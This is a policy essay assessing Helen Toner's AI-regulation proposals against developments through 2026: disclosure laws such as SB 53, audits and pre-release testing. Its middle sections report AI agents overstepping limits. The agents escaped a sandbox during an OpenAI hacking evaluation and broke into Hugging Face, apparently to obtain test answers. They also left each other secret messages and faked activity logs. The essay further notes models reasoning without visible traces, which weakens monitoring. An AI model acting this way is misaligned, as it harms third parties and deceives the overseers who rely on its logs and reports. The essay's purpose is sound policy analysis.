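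This is a good answer to anyone who wants no rules at all, since a science too young to show that a product is dangerous can't show that it's safe either. A better version of the objection is that lawmakers may write today's bad tests into law and get stuck with them. Toner and Fist had said much the same in 2023 about prescribed danger tests. Most of Toner's Senate list avoids the problem, because a company can report which tests it ran even if the law doesn't prescribe any. Licensed auditors are harder to defend, because a licence should mean that the holder can check a company against some standard, and AI auditors had very few.

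When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its boldest predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

### Whether rules would help China

Hawley said many earlier witnesses had told the subcommittee that Congress should do little or nothing, for fear of losing the AI race to China. Andreessen makes a strong version of this argument in his essay. He thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it instead of the West, so American companies should build it as fast as they can.

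Toner, who had studied Chinese AI for years, called this an all-purpose excuse. China was regulating its own AI companies quite heavily, its economy was in trouble, and American export controls had made advanced chips hard to get. She concluded in her written statement that China was "far from being poised to overtake the United States."

She also denied that regulation has to slow innovation. When new rules made banks pay for fraudulent credit card charges, she said, the banks invented better security. She thought sensible rules could similarly help AI by winning people's trust, since surveys showed that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI.

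The credit card rule was about who pays for losses, so it supports Toner's proposal on liability but gives little support to those on disclosure and audits. Mistrust can't have been holding AI back much if hundreds of millions of people were already using it. China's weakness in 2024 was a poor basis for a law meant to last, because China could catch up. Her best reply, which doesn't depend on China, is that a company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford to write a report about it.

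Opponents can answer that the report is only a first step. Toner wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight, and she praised Blumenthal and Hawley's draft framework, which would have required companies to get a licence for high-risk AI development. She granted that heavy-handed regulation can hold back innovation considerably. People who agree that her six building blocks are cheap may still oppose them because they fear Congress will add stricter rules later.

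Saunders raised the risk of theft, which Andreessen's argument leaves out. He said that for long periods during his three years at OpenAI, he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the security controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A foreign government that stole such models would benefit from American research without having to do it. An outside audit that covered security would slow a company down a little, but it could also prevent China from getting its models.

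## What became of the proposals, 2025 to December 2026

Toner argued that nobody can reliably predict AI, and most of the forecasts made since then have turned out wrong. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, graded 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected faster progress than most people did, but in 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

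AI researchers were no better at predicting progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one that its AI agents had found.

Todd thinks he partly misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another year and a half, while one who keeps doubling the score expects 32%.

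The forecasting errors mostly went in one direction, which Toner doesn't mention in her argument. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also found that their own very aggressive scenario had been too fast. They estimated measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. A government that added a delay to the companies' forecasts would have predicted progress quite well. But it couldn't have known in 2024 that this would work, and the record covers only 18 months.

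### Interpretability since the talk

Toner hoped that people might understand neural networks much better in five or ten years. Less than three years later, two leading interpretability teams had stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic's team had long tried to break networks into parts and explain how the parts work together, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

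One reason is that AI models are becoming harder to monitor from outside. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can plan to cheat without writing the plan down, a monitor has to look at the activity inside the network.

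Anthropic uses some monitors built on tools that turn this activity into text, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Toner's hope may still come true, since she gave it five to ten years. For now, researchers are getting useful warning signs without understanding the whole system, much as they did with the honesty detector behind her example.

### Disclosure becomes law

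When Toner spoke, no American law required an AI company to publish its plans for managing the risks of its most capable models. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. There is no good evidence that her talk influenced either law or the EU's rules, which lawmakers had largely settled before she gave it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. O'Melveny, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but has not taken effect yet.

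| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

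California's SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that companies had only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". This is close to what Toner and Fist recommended in 2023, with reporting first and requirements later. Their plan therefore includes a low standard at the start, which has to be raised later for the plan to work.

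The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models go beyond reporting. Most of the leading American companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

Toner wanted companies to tell the public what their systems can do, and SB 53 makes them publish a good deal. But CalMatters (2025) found that nobody can get their incident reports through a public records request. The state shares the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and will publish its own report on incidents starting in 2027. Secrecy may make companies more willing to admit mistakes, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually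 complying".

### The escapes of summer 2026

That summer, a break-in by OpenAI's models tested incident reporting. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It ran them as agents, which operate a computer by themselves, in an isolated part of its network. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they had inferred that the company might have the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

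Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It also told the public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

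California's AI law, SB 53, didn't require a report of the attack at Hugging Face, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". None of the incidents that the law covers had happened. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

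Under the law's remaining category, deception, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. Outside investigators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. There was therefore at least an argument for reporting the incident, although the investigators published these findings only after Snow had testified.

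Toner, by then CSET's executive director, responded in a Fortune commentary on 28 July. She wrote that the public knew about the attack only because both companies had chosen to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell even a government. Her criticism seems right for the United States but may be too sweeping for Europe. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, though it is debatable whether that covers an internal test like this one.

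Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute soon announced that agents had also escaped their limits during tests. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company hadn't disclosed. California later alleged that OpenAI officials had told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing. Many of these may have been minor, but the public had heard about only a few.

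On 24 August Toner joined a panel in Washington on the escapes, hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). According to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the panel discussed the limits of incident reporting, the shortage of technical staff in government, and who is liable for an agent's crimes. LawAI recorded that its panelist, Mackenzie Arnold, wanted mandatory reports and a power to investigate serious incidents. CSET researchers had already called for mandatory reporting the previous autumn, according to *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025).

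OpenAI came to accept part of this view. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had previously opposed the law. The obvious change would be to widen the law's definition of an incident. Wei and Heim's definition, which includes events that could have caused harm, would easily have covered the hack. But it would also bring in many more reports, and the Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security problem at an AI company.

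California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that Bonta relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and accused the company of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. The case supports Toner's view that older laws already cover a good deal of AI. But lawsuits also give companies a reason to write as few incident reports as possible if they expect the reports to be used against them. American aviation addresses this problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. An AI law could do something similar without protecting companies that act recklessly.

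### Audits on the companies' terms

American law still doesn't require frontier AI companies to hire outside safety auditors. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, left audits out of his later bill, SB 53.

OpenAI's treatment of the investigators shows why this matters. After the Hugging Face attack, it let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigate. Mission Local reported that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public learned much more from their report than it would have otherwise, but a financial audit with such limits would be of little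 use to shareholders.

The White House has since pushed for regular audits without making them law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check the companies against.

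Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks the problem will last beyond January (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Cotra supports outside evaluation but worries that the science can't yet support talk of "auditing". She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. On this view, disclosure and better measurement would come first among Toner's proposals, and formal audits later. Some audits can start now, though, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or fixed a known security hole.

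Toner has also suggested going further than occasional audits. In her Fortune commentary she pointed to "resident examiners", government officials who work inside large banks. An examiner at OpenAI might have asked about the irregular activity in May, two months before Hugging Face announced the attack.

### Tests before and after release

Governments have gained the most practical experience in measurement. The American testing institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, described the center's work on voluntary standards for AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). Toner wrote in July that the White House had taken a hands-off approach in 2025 but now required safety tests, in practice though not by law, before the most advanced models were widely released.

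She thought these tests came too late. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased. She proposed giving the same tests to the most capable internal models on a regular schedule, perhaps every three months. This should take fairly little extra work, because the tests already exist. Testing would still carry its own risk, since the escape happened during a test and the British institute's agents also got out of bounds during one.

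The tests may not give enough warning. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If an ability improves steadily, testers can see that it is approaching a threshold. If it appears all at once, the company may already be using the model internally when a test first detects it. Frequent tests would shorten that delay but not remove it, so a government worried about sudden jumps needs some protections in place beforehand.

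### How Toner's view developed

Toner's thinking changed after the talk, mainly about how governments should respond to a warning. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, a 2025 essay in her newsletter, she developed the idea of adaptation buffers, the time between a new AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available. The first model with a new ability is usually very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. If, hypothetically, an ability cost $100 million at first and the price fell tenfold every year, a small criminal group could have it for $100,000 after three years. She thought governments should use that time to build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because trying to prevent the ability's spread indefinitely would probably fail and would require very intrusive controls.

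Adaptation buffers give no protection against the first system with a new ability, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The following week, Toner commented on controlling what happens inside AI companies, which the buffers do little to address.

In a June 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates About the Future of AI*, Toner set out three questions that divide experts: how far current methods can go, how much AI can speed up its own improvement, and whether future systems will still be tools. The third matters most for regulation. If AI remains a tool, the law can mostly deal with the people who use it, but the agents at OpenAI, which had been told to hack, attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

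Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, firmly see AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They agree with Toner that policy shouldn't depend on one forecast. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research and tracking how people use AI and how it fails, and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. But they worry much more than she does that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

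Events since then have partly supported both sides. AI test scores rose much faster than most people expected, but Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The attack on Hugging Face got past OpenAI's containment, but an ordinary company's defences then stopped it. That is a good argument for resilience, though it would be unwise to count on every victim noticing in time.

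### Whether to wait for evidence

Narayanan also helped write *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), an article in Science by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. Their proposals, which are close to Toner's, include testing before release, monitoring for harm afterwards, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. These rules answer the complaint that nobody knows enough to regulate AI, because they are meant to produce that knowledge.

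Politicians may take "evidence-based" as a reason to wait. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI give a good argument against waiting in *Radical Optionality*, an essay that otherwise warns against overregulation. They point out that governments need years to hire experts, set up ways of getting information and create the legal powers they might use. Governments that begin only when the evidence of danger is overwhelming may understand the problem but be unable to act.

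Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 in 2024, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two years later, AI agents had broken into another company, and the state had neither mandatory audits nor a reporting rule that its officials thought applied. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Two of the bill's opponents in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal. He may be right, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the time of the attack, and California could have spent those two years learning how to run an audit.
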